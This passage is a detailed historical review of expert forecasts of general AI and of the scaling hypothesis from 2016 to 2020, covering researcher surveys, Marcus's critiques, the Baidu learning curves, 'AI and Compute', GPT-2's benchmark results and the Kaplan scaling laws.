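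The 2018 survey gives indirect evidence on whether experts thought generality depended on a missing concept. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when many narrow systems could together do a given share of human tasks, and when a single broadly capable system could do the same share alone. Respondents who thought a concept was missing should have expected the broad system much later. For 90% of tasks, the median forecast was 25 years for narrow systems and 32.5 years for a broad one. For 99%, it was 50 years for both. Either most respondents saw no special obstacle to generality, or they thought even narrow systems would need new ideas to cover the last few tasks.

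### Did the dates move between 2016 and 2019?

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran most of their survey in September and October 2019, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. They contacted authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences and used 289 answers for the main forecast. The even-chance date was 2060. When they applied their statistical method to the 2016 answers, they got 2058 rather than the original 2061, so the date had hardly changed.

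The 2016 and 2019 surveys are only loosely comparable because the 2019 definition was easier to satisfy. A machine had to do more than 90% of tasks instead of all of them, and it no longer had to be cheaper than human workers. If experts' views had not changed, the forecast date should have been somewhat earlier. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which reran the 2016 questions, warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable for this reason.

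Zhang and colleagues made a better comparison by asking the 2016 respondents the original question again, and could match 49 people's answers. This group's forecast date for general AI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the difference was not statistically significant and depended on how the question was asked. Among the 27 people who named years, the median wait for an even chance fell from 47 years to 40. Among the 22 who named probabilities, the median chance of arrival within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Neither group is large enough to show a trend, but three years of rapid progress in deep learning had not produced a clear shift towards earlier dates.

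The 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the 2019 survey used a stricter criterion. It counted a task as achieved only once somebody had done it and made it public, whereas the 2016 survey required only that a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year. The forecast date for AI to write a *New York Times* best-seller moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent language models may have been the reason. Their statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the milestone dates as a whole had changed.

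They also found no link between the two kinds of forecast. People who expected a milestone soon did not tend to expect human-level AI soon. That would make sense if respondents thought of each task as a separate engineering project. On the scaling view, progress on such tasks is evidence of how far the general method has come, so the two kinds of date should be correlated. The test is weak, though, because each person answered only three milestone questions and wording effects added a lot of noise.

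### Language as a list of separate tasks

The 2016 respondents were fairly optimistic about language. The figures below, from Grace and colleagues, are the number of years until an even chance that the task would be feasible:

| Task | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 7.2 |
| Translate as well as a fluent person with no training in translation | 8 |
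| Write short Python programs for simple algorithms | 8.2 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 |
| Write a novel or story that becomes a *New York Times* best-seller | 33 |

Respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years. One of these, expected in 9.4 years, was learning to recognise a new object from a single labelled picture. Existing networks often needed hundreds of examples, according to the questionnaire.

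These respondents cannot have thought that AI was about to stall, but the survey had no question about whether translation, essay writing and programming would arrive separately or as by-products of training one model on a large amount of text. It allowed a laboratory to build a new system for each task, and each respondent saw only four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random. A researcher who held the breakthrough view could have given all the dates in the table without inconsistency by imagining five specialised programs. A question about whether one system would do all five would have distinguished that researcher from one who held the scaling view.

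### The argued case for missing ideas

People who wrote or spoke at length gave reasons for their views, which tick-box survey answers don't show. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published the fullest statement of the period in January 2018. His paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* lists ten concerns about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and concludes that deep learning must be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence.

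Marcus argued first that networks need far more data than people do. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can use the word immediately, whereas a network typically needed thousands of examples or more. Second, he argued that networks learn shallow patterns that transfer badly. A program that played the video game Breakout at a superhuman level failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. Third, he argued that networks have no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence, and he cited experiments in which they failed to combine familiar commands in unfamiliar ways. Fourth, he argued that they struggled with inferences that go beyond what a text states.

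His fifth concern was that it was hard to see why a network gave a particular answer. The sixth was that researchers had no good way to build in existing knowledge, such as the fact that Prince William is taller than his baby son, which people know without being told. Seventh, a network could learn that taller children have larger vocabularies without representing that growing up causes both. Eighth, the method assumed a stable world, which made it risky for subjects such as politics or flu epidemics. Ninth, networks could be fooled, for example into mistaking a pattern of yellow and black stripes for a school bus. Tenth, they were hard to engineer with, because a system that worked in one setting was not guaranteed to work in another.

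Of Marcus's ten concerns, those about hierarchy, inference and causation support the breakthrough view, because they suggest that a bigger network of the same kind would keep making the same mistakes. The concerns about transparency, trust and engineering could all be correct and general AI could still arrive on schedule, but in an unreliable form. The need for data would make the requirement in a compute-based forecast large but still finite. Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computing resources there might be little need for any other technique.

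His evidence on that point was incomplete because he did not show how the failures changed as networks grew. He did show convincingly that the networks of the time failed in these ways, and he qualified most of his headings with "thus far." Banko and Brill had plotted a curve of improvement for choosing between confusable words, and it was still rising at the end. Without a similar curve for inference or causation, a reader in 2018 could not tell whether the failures would persist or shrink. Marcus proposed combining networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and variables of older AI programs. He later raised similar objections to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

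Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence*, published in November 2018, collects interviews with 23 prominent people in the field, including Marcus. Many named something that machines lacked. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought the main obstacle was getting machines to learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal reasoning, thought machines needed models of cause and effect. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, rejected the kind of hybrid Marcus wanted and expected networks to do the reasoning themselves.

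Ford also asked his interviewees by what year there would be an even chance that general AI existed. Eighteen answered, most on condition of anonymity, and their average was 2099. Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks the latest, 2200. The group expected general AI much later than the survey respondents did, and the interviews show why. They talked about abilities that AI lacked and how researchers might supply them. However, Ford chose his 23 interviewees for their prominence, so they are not a representative sample of the field. They also disagreed about what was missing. LeCun wanted a better way for networks to learn from raw observation, which is closer to the weak scaling hypothesis than to McCarthy's position.

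### Where compute entered the models

Few people built explicit forecast models in these years. A review on the funder Coefficient Giving's website describes forecasting human-level AI as a small field. It says much of the recent work came from AI Impacts and built on earlier efforts by Moravec, Kurzweil and a few institutes.

One simple model was part of the 2016 survey. Robin Hanson had proposed asking researchers how long they had worked in their own subfield, and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. If someone has worked for t years and the subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance, then at a constant rate the remaining wait is

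t × (1 − f) / f

One forecasting method extrapolates from researchers' estimates of past progress. If a researcher has seen the field cover 10% of the distance to human-level performance in ten years, the method predicts another 90 years to go. Hanson had found that this gave much later dates than asking researchers directly. The method draws on what researchers know best, but its only input is time. It assumes that the rate of progress will stay the same, and computing power affects the answer only through its contribution to past progress. Researchers' experience contradicted the assumption of a constant rate. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 10% said it had been faster in the first. If larger training runs caused the acceleration, and developers were about to make them larger still, the method would give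 dates that were much too late.

Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy studied risk instead of forecasting dates. In 2017 Barrett and Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI, and all three then used it to analyse a disagreement between Bostrom and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. Engineers use fault trees to study accidents, starting with the accident and working back through the combinations of events that could cause it. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, its probability is the product of theirs. The events in this tree included someone building an AI that could improve itself, the AI becoming superintelligent, and people failing to contain it or give it safe goals.

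In a tree like this, computing power can enter only through the probability that an analyst assigns to an event. An analyst who thought that scale might suffice could raise the probability that someone builds the first self-improving AI, but the tree would not record the reason. It would also give no way to update the number when a laboratory trained a network a hundred times larger and measured its abilities. That was reasonable for a tree meant to show where people could intervene to prevent a catastrophe. Like The Uncertain Future in 2009, it left the relation between compute and ability to the analyst's judgement.

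## 2012 to 2019: who expected scale to work, and what they wrote at the time

Between 2012 and 2019, a few people took positions on the scaling hypothesis in talks, essays and technical papers, but surveys did not include questions about it. Documents from the time matter more than later accounts because, once GPT-3 had succeeded, people could easily believe they had expected it. It also matters whether a document claimed that existing methods and more compute could be enough for general AI, and whether it gave a number or date that could prove wrong.

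### Sutskever on large networks

Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who later co-founded OpenAI, was among the earliest and most confident believers in scale. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reports on talks that he and Jeff Dean gave while both worked at Google. They expected large ten-layer networks to match people at any perception task that a person can do in a tenth of a second. They based the number of layers loosely on neuroscience. A neuron fires about ten times in a tenth of a second, so the brain must complete such a task in about ten successive steps, the same number as a ten-layer network. The speakers assumed there would be enough training data, and they admitted that their confidence came from experiments, not theory.

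*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) extended deep learning to tasks such as translation, where both input and output are sequences. One network turned a sentence into a list of numbers, and a second turned the list into a sentence in another language. Sutskever concluded his presentation of the work that December by saying that success was guaranteed for anyone who trained a very big network on a big enough data set. University of Toronto course slides from 2018 repeat the phrase "success is guaranteed" and his argument about ten-layer networks, so both were in circulation by then.

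He explained his reasons on a 2015 podcast, which Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* transcribes. In the early 2000s, researchers widely believed that nobody could train a network with ten hidden layers. They had been starting training with random connections that were too weak, so each layer shrank the signal until nothing was left at the output, and the training program had nothing to improve. The same simple algorithm worked with stronger starting connections. Researchers had mistaken a wrong setting for a limit of the method, which was a good reason to distrust other supposed limits, although somebody still had to find the right setting.

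Sutskever told Beyer, in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that anyone who trained a very large, deep network on a lot of data would "almost necessarily succeed". By success he meant good results on a particular task, usually one with many labelled examples. He later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Ilya Sutskever*, that he became confident in deep networks in 2010 or 2011, after his colleague James Martens had trained a ten-layer network from scratch. Neither source gives a date for general AI or an estimate of how large a network it would need.

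### One learning system, and "prosaic" AI

In June 2015, Jacob Cannell made a more general argument in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that the brain is mostly a general learning system that acquires its skills from experience, rather than a collection of specialised modules designed by evolution. If he was right, developers could build one general learner, make it large enough and let it learn the rest, instead of copying the brain module by module. He thought human-like AI might be surprisingly close, but he gave no year.

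*The Scaling Hypothesis* cites Cannell's post when it compares a scalable architecture to the brain. The argument is evidence that some general learning system works at the size of a brain, but it is weaker evidence that the neural networks of 2015 were such a system.

Karnofsky considered a similar possibility in a 2016 background essay for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He wrote that a few broadly applicable approaches might bring rapid progress on a very wide range of intellectual tasks, and connected this with the intuition that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. This forecast covered every route to transformative AI, so it doesn't show how much weight he put on scale.

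Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came closer to stating the scaling view in *Prosaic AI alignment* (November 2016). By "prosaic" AI he meant general AI built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He found it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce quick human judgements, and that developers could reach human-level ability by adding memory and training it with some variant of existing reinforcement learning.

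Christiano wanted safety researchers to prepare for prosaic AI, built with existing methods, partly because they could already study those methods. His argument required only a meaningful chance that prosaic AI would be built, and he did not predict when. He also allowed that it might take a good deal more engineering, so "existing methods" meant the methods researchers were already exploring rather than a finished design.

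### The Baidu learning curves

Sutskever, Cannell and Christiano had no measured curve covering several kinds of task when they made their arguments. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu supplied one in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using the equivalent of about 50 years of computing on one graphics chip.

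For each task, they took one or more leading network designs and cut a large data set into portions, each about twice the size of the one before. They then searched for the model size and training settings that gave the lowest error on each portion. Larger portions needed larger models. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving up to about 860 hours.

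When the best model for each portion was used, the error followed a power law:

ε(m) = α × m^β

Here ε is the error on new examples, m is the amount of training data, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The exponent β is negative, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same fraction, 10^β. The last two columns below follow from the fitted exponents if the power law continues.

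| Task | Exponent β | Error after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% lower | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% lower | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation | −0.128 | 26% lower | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 19% lower | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% lower | 36,000 times |

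Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that four times or twice the data, respectively, halves the error. Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the real exponents were so much closer to zero. They also found that changing the network design moved the curve up or down but hardly changed its slope. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent, as did two designs for speech recognition.

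Hestness and colleagues concluded that developers could predict how accurate a model would become with more data, how large it would need to be, and how much computing power it would need to reach a target accuracy. Hardware companies could use these scaling curves to estimate how much a faster chip would help. Researchers could compare designs on small data sets and enlarge the best one. They called data and compute a lower-risk complement to the search for better designs, which often depended on "unreliable epiphany".

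The power law covered only the middle part of the curve. With too little data, which on the image task meant fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object, a network did no better than guessing. With enough data, the researchers expected to reach an error that more data could not remove, for example because some labels were wrong, though none of their four real tasks had reached it. Some large models also had more error than the power law predicted until the researchers adjusted the training settings.

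That adjustment is one reason for caution. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of such studies, accepts that the later ones found power laws over many orders of magnitude of data. But it treats the power law as no more than a good candidate, because researchers had rarely run statistical tests or compared it with other formulas.

A forecaster in 2017 could also have found the language results discouraging. The word models trained on up to 40% of a collection of about a billion words, and on the measured curve, halving their error would have taken more than ten trillion words. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve much. Developers now train on trillions of tokens, though with different network designs. In 2017 the curve was good evidence that more data and larger models would reduce error. It didn't show which new abilities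 lower error would bring, and Hestness and colleagues made no forecast of general AI.

### "AI and Compute" and its critics

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez in May 2018, gives a doubling time of 3.4 months for the compute used in the largest training runs since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records the doubling time as first published, 3.5 months. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed this trend to their survey respondents in summer 2018.

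Where possible, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in each network and multiplied by the number of training examples and passes through the data. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their theoretical maximum speed. For AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. They aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three, which is precise enough for growth this large.

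Most of the increase in compute came from developers paying to use more chips at once. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, since the largest runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But on capability, OpenAI's post claimed only that more compute seemed to bring predictably better performance "within many current domains".

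It also listed important results that needed little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design later used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Its training run took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of what DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used. So the transformer took little compute to invent and test, though later models built on it used enormous amounts. This fits the weak scaling hypothesis at least as well as the strong one.

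Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long the growth in training compute would remain affordable. Compute per training run was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. At that pace, the largest run would cost $20 billion, roughly a large technology company's whole research budget, within about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of the US economy, in five or six. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to last another five years on existing hardware technology, a forecast Carey called bold.

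Carey then asked which milestones the trend would reach before it stopped. One was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. With Moravec's low estimate of the brain's speed, this came to about 200 petaflop/s-days, less than the 1,860 that AlphaGo Zero had already used. With the median of the estimates Carey used, it came to about 7 million, which the trend would reach in 3.5 years. He also considered 300 years of brain simulation, which would take the trend only 14 months longer to reach. This was roughly the time AlphaGo Zero's practice games would have taken at an hour each. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems would still take far more compute than the trend could reach.

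He cautioned that a system with as much compute as a brain would match an 18-year-old only if its algorithm learned as efficiently as a person does, with similar data and built-in knowledge. Supporters of the breakthrough view would deny that assumption.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (December 2018), Ben Garfinkel pointed out that the same data could support later dates. Suppose a forecaster has watched AI improve since 2012 and then learns that compute grew 300,000-fold over that time. More of the same improvement must then have come from compute, and less from better algorithms. On this reading, each unit of compute had produced less improvement than people thought, and progress will slow if developers soon run out of money for larger runs.

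The data should move a forecast earlier or later depending on what the forecaster already believed about compute and whether the required amount of compute could be reached before the money ran out. Carey's milestones suggested that it might be, but only to someone who accepted the comparison with the brain.

The 3.4-month doubling time did not last. At that rate, the largest run of May 2020 should have used around 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had announced in October 2017. *The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that GPT-3 used about twice as much. Carey's median figure for the 18-year milestone is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Developers took about seven years to come near it, twice as long as the trend implied. The forecast that failed was about spending and hardware, so its failure is not evidence against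 the scaling hypothesis.

### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei now says he already held a much stronger view than the one in the 2018 post. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he told Patel about an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It argued that clever new techniques mattered little compared with seven factors. Four were the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. Another was an objective that could keep driving improvement at any scale, such as predicting text or reaching a goal. The last two concerned numerical stability, so that training would not break down as networks grew.

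This account is a recollection, and the document's date is uncertain because Amodei placed it in 2017 but also said that GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, had just come out. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he thought it had perhaps a 50% chance of working out. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues recognised the scaling hypothesis in 2019 and 2020. These statements are compatible if he had the idea in 2017 and saw convincing measurements for language two years later. In that case, saying that he expected scale to work in 2017 would overstate his confidence.

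In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei described how he came to the scaling hypothesis. He was new to AI when he joined Baidu's speech-recognition group, where he had plenty of data and chips. He tried simple changes, such as adding layers and training for longer, and the results consistently improved. He assumed this was specific to speech until Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn" and he saw similar patterns in video games and robotics.

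Documents from the time support part of this story. A 2016 paper on Baidu's speech system, with Amodei as first author, plotted error against the amount of training data, and Hestness and colleagues cite it as an early example of a power law. But Amodei's later description is the only evidence for the broader claim that new methods hardly mattered.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and a reply

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar claim publicly in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, published in March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had first built their knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but progress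 levelled off, and programs that relied on search or learning overtook them as computing became cheaper.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, one of Ford's interviewees, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successful systems had not learned everything by themselves. For example, human designers gave image-recognition networks a structure that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. People also choose the network's design and prepare huge labelled data sets, which children don't need. Brooks also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper as quickly as before.

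Brooks was right that the winning methods contained human ideas. Sutton could answer that recognising an object wherever it appears in a picture is a very general idea, unlike a rule about what a cat looks like, and that such ideas are useful because they let a system learn more from extra compute. Sutton's essay therefore supports working on methods that scale. It doesn't claim that researchers already had all the methods they needed, and it gives no date.

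### How the documents compare

| Person and document | Written before GPT-3? | Existing methods plus compute enough for general AI? | Number or date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, talks and interviews to about 2015 | Yes | Claimed success on particular tasks | None for general AI |
| Cannell, 2015 | Yes | Largely, if the system learns as generally as a brain | "Close", but no year |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Yes | Possibly, with a few broad approaches | At least 10% within 20 years, by any route |
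| Christiano, 2016 | Yes | Plausibly, with further engineering | No date |
| Amodei, "Big Blob of Compute", 2017 or 2018 | Known only from later recollection | Yes, by his later account | None that he has reported |
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Yes | Did not discuss it | Error on four kinds of task |
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | Yes | Did not claim it | Growth of compute, but no date for AI |
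| Sutton, 2019 | Yes | General methods win, but perhaps not existing ones | None |

Christiano's essay is the clearest public statement that existing ideas might be enough, and the Baidu study has the best numbers. Nobody in the table combined the two by predicting what a language model could do at a given size. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of."

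Moravec and Legg had given dates much earlier, but both expected researchers to find further algorithms along the way, so an early date is poor evidence that someone held the scaling view. In 2017, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Yet in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he guessed that "we do *not* get AGI just by scaling ChatGPT" and that it would take surprisingly long from there. He still meant only years, adding that a child conceived that month might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which in the United States would mean about September 2028.

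In her 2020 model, Cotra assumed that enough compute could produce transformative AI with methods much like existing ones. Her median date was still 2050, because she thought the necessary compute would take decades to become affordable. Yudkowsky thought important ideas were missing, but he could expect AI early because he thought they might come soon.

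## 2019 to early 2020: GPT-2 and the first scaling laws for language models

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt translation, summarisation and question answering without having been trained specifically for any of them. In January 2020, an OpenAI team that included several people who had worked on GPT-2 published formulas for how a language model's error falls as the model gets larger. Baidu researchers had measured similar curves in 2017, but with a separate system for each task.

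### Predicting the next token

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. During training, the program looks up the token that really came next and calculates

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to that token. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. Researchers average this over many tokens. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Researchers also quote perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

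Branwen's argument that a model needs knowledge to remove its last errors applies to any text. In the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave a more specific argument. Web pages often contain both a task and its answer. One page they found quotes a Canadian politician in French and then gives the English. To predict the English words well, a model has to do some translating. They guessed that a large enough model would learn many such tasks as a by-product of prediction, and that a user could then get it to perform one by writing text that the answer would naturally follow.

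It was unclear how strongly training would encourage models to learn such knowledge. In a hypothetical example, *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares a model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle with one that guesses between "he" and "she". Their losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. If knowledge reduces the loss so little, it might appear only in models far larger than anyone could afford.

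### What GPT-2 could do

Radford and colleagues trained four models of the same design, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The largest is GPT-2. They wanted text that covered as many kinds of task as possible, but raw copies of the web contained many unintelligible pages. They therefore collected only pages linked on the forum Reddit, and only if the link had earned at least three points from other users. The resulting collection, WebText, had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.

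The GPT-2 researchers called their tests zero-shot because they never adjusted the model's parameters for a task. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a summary, to the end of an article. For translation and factual questions, they put a few solved examples in the prompt, which researchers would now call few-shot. The scores below for reading comprehension, summarization and translation measure overlap with human answers, out of 100.

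| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% correct | 59.2% for the best earlier system |
| Work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas) | 70.7% correct | 7 points lower for the best earlier system |
| Answer questions about a passage (CoQA) | 55 | 89 for people, and nearly that for the best trained system |
| Summarise a news article | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article, 32.8 for the best system |
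| Translate English into French | 5 | Slightly more for swapping words one by one |
| Translate French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without translated examples |
| Answer factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% correct | 30% to 50% for systems that look up the answer |

GPT-2 did best on the tasks closest to its training, such as LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The passages are chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess the word. GPT-2 first scored 52.7%, and most of its wrong answers were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. A filter that ruled out common words raised the score to 63.2%. The Winograd test has only 273 examples, so a gain of seven points is about 19 more correct answers.

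On CoQA, a question-answering test, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the 127,000 examples they had trained on. But Radford and colleagues found that it often relied on simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. When prompted with "TL;DR:" to summarize articles, it wrote text that resembled summaries but confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. Its score fell from 21.4 to 15.0 without the prompt, so it was at least responding to the request.

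The French results surprised Radford and colleagues because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText. They later found only 10 megabytes of French in it, about 1/500 of the amount researchers usually used to train translation systems without translated examples.

OpenAI also checked whether GPT-2 scored well because test material had appeared in its training data. The overlap raised scores slightly. On LAMBADA, excluding every passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

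Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice. Other readers paid more attention to its fluent writing. OpenAI wondered publicly whether the model was too dangerous to release, and in December 2019 *The Economist* printed an interview with it. For a forecaster, the trend across the four models was more informative than GPT-2's practical usefulness or its fluency. LAMBADA accuracy rose with size from 46% to 55%, 60% and 63%, and the smallest model answered no more than 1% of the factual questions correctly. All four models would also have improved with longer training. One training method was making progress, though from a very low level, on both translation and question answering, which the 2016 survey of researchers had listed as separate milestones.

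### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus's essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, responded to the enthusiasm for GPT-2. Marcus treated the model as a test of an old philosophical question, whether a mind can learn nearly everything from experience or needs a good deal built in. GPT-2 starts with no grammar and no concept of objects, space or time. He was impressed that it wrote grammatically, stayed on topic, and continued a sentence about growing up in Athens by saying that the speaker spoke fluent Greek.

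GPT-2 couldn't keep track of what was happening in a passage. It gave a total of five when one trophy was added to two on a table, and 24 when four plates each held one cookie. Given a prompt about someone who grew up in Hamburg, it wrote that the person spoke fluent English. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark written by Marcus, who concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. In February 2020, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) again proposed a hybrid system.

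Marcus's main argument was that prediction is not understanding. Sutskever had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus answered that people constantly understand words they didn't predict. This shows that a person can understand without predicting perfectly, but it doesn't refute Sutskever's claim about what perfect prediction would involve. The trophy example rather supports that claim, because the best prediction after "the total number is" is "three", and GPT-2 failed to make that prediction, which requires counting the trophies.

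Marcus had only indirect evidence on the separate question of whether a larger model would do better. He pointed out that networks the psychologist Jeffrey Elman trained on language in the 1990s, with 8 million times less data, had much the same problems with reasoning. That is a fair reason not to expect quick gains. But over the same period, the output had gone from sentences of two or three words to coherent paragraphs, and Marcus did not compare GPT-2 with its smaller versions.

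Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* later described a recurring pattern in which Marcus lists tasks that supposedly need real intelligence, and a bigger model of the same kind then does them. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right, but he thought the underlying problem remained. The remaining, narrower dispute is whether a falling error rate on such examples will ever amount to reliable reasoning.

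### Power laws in parameters, data and compute

The same month, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss changes with scale. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from an enlarged version of WebText. When only one factor limited the model, the loss followed a power law in that factor:

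L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens and their positions into numbers. D is the number of training tokens. C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, assuming the developer chooses the best model size for the budget.

| Factor | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss | Range of the fit |
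|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 16% lower | 9,000 times | Six orders of magnitude |
| Data | 20% lower | 1,500 times | More than two |
| Compute | 11% lower | 1 million times | Eight |

The curves showed no sign of bending at the top of these ranges. The loss on books and Wikipedia fell along with the loss on WebText, so the improvement was not limited to one collection of text. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. LSTMs, an older design, matched transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones, where more context was available, so the results don't show that every type of network would work as well if it were large enough.

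Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and longer training. They fitted the loss after S training steps as

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

where N_c and S_c are constants. The first term falls as the model grows, and the second as training continues. When they minimised the total for a given amount of compute, the second term always came out at about a tenth of the first, which is the ratio of the two exponents. The second term falls so steeply that a model ten times larger needs only about 26% more steps to keep that ratio. A developer should therefore spend most of any extra compute on size, and stop training while the loss is still about 10% above the level where it would settle. Their measurements gave similar advice. With ten times the compute, the best model was about five times larger and trained on about twice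 as much data.

This seems surprising given the table, where extra data lowers the loss more than extra parameters do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Enlarging the model therefore makes better use of the data a developer already has. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that big models might matter more than big data.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" noted that its own formulas could not hold forever. If training data grew as slowly with compute as the paper recommended, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two predictions met at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, though the compute and model size could each be ten times higher or lower. The paper speculated that Transformer language models might reach their best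 possible performance around that point.

### A worked example, and a confusion of units

GPT-3 came close to that point within months. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, extended the compute curve by two orders of magnitude and found at most a slight departure from it. Their fit was

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

with C in petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.048, or 0.895, a cut of about 10%.

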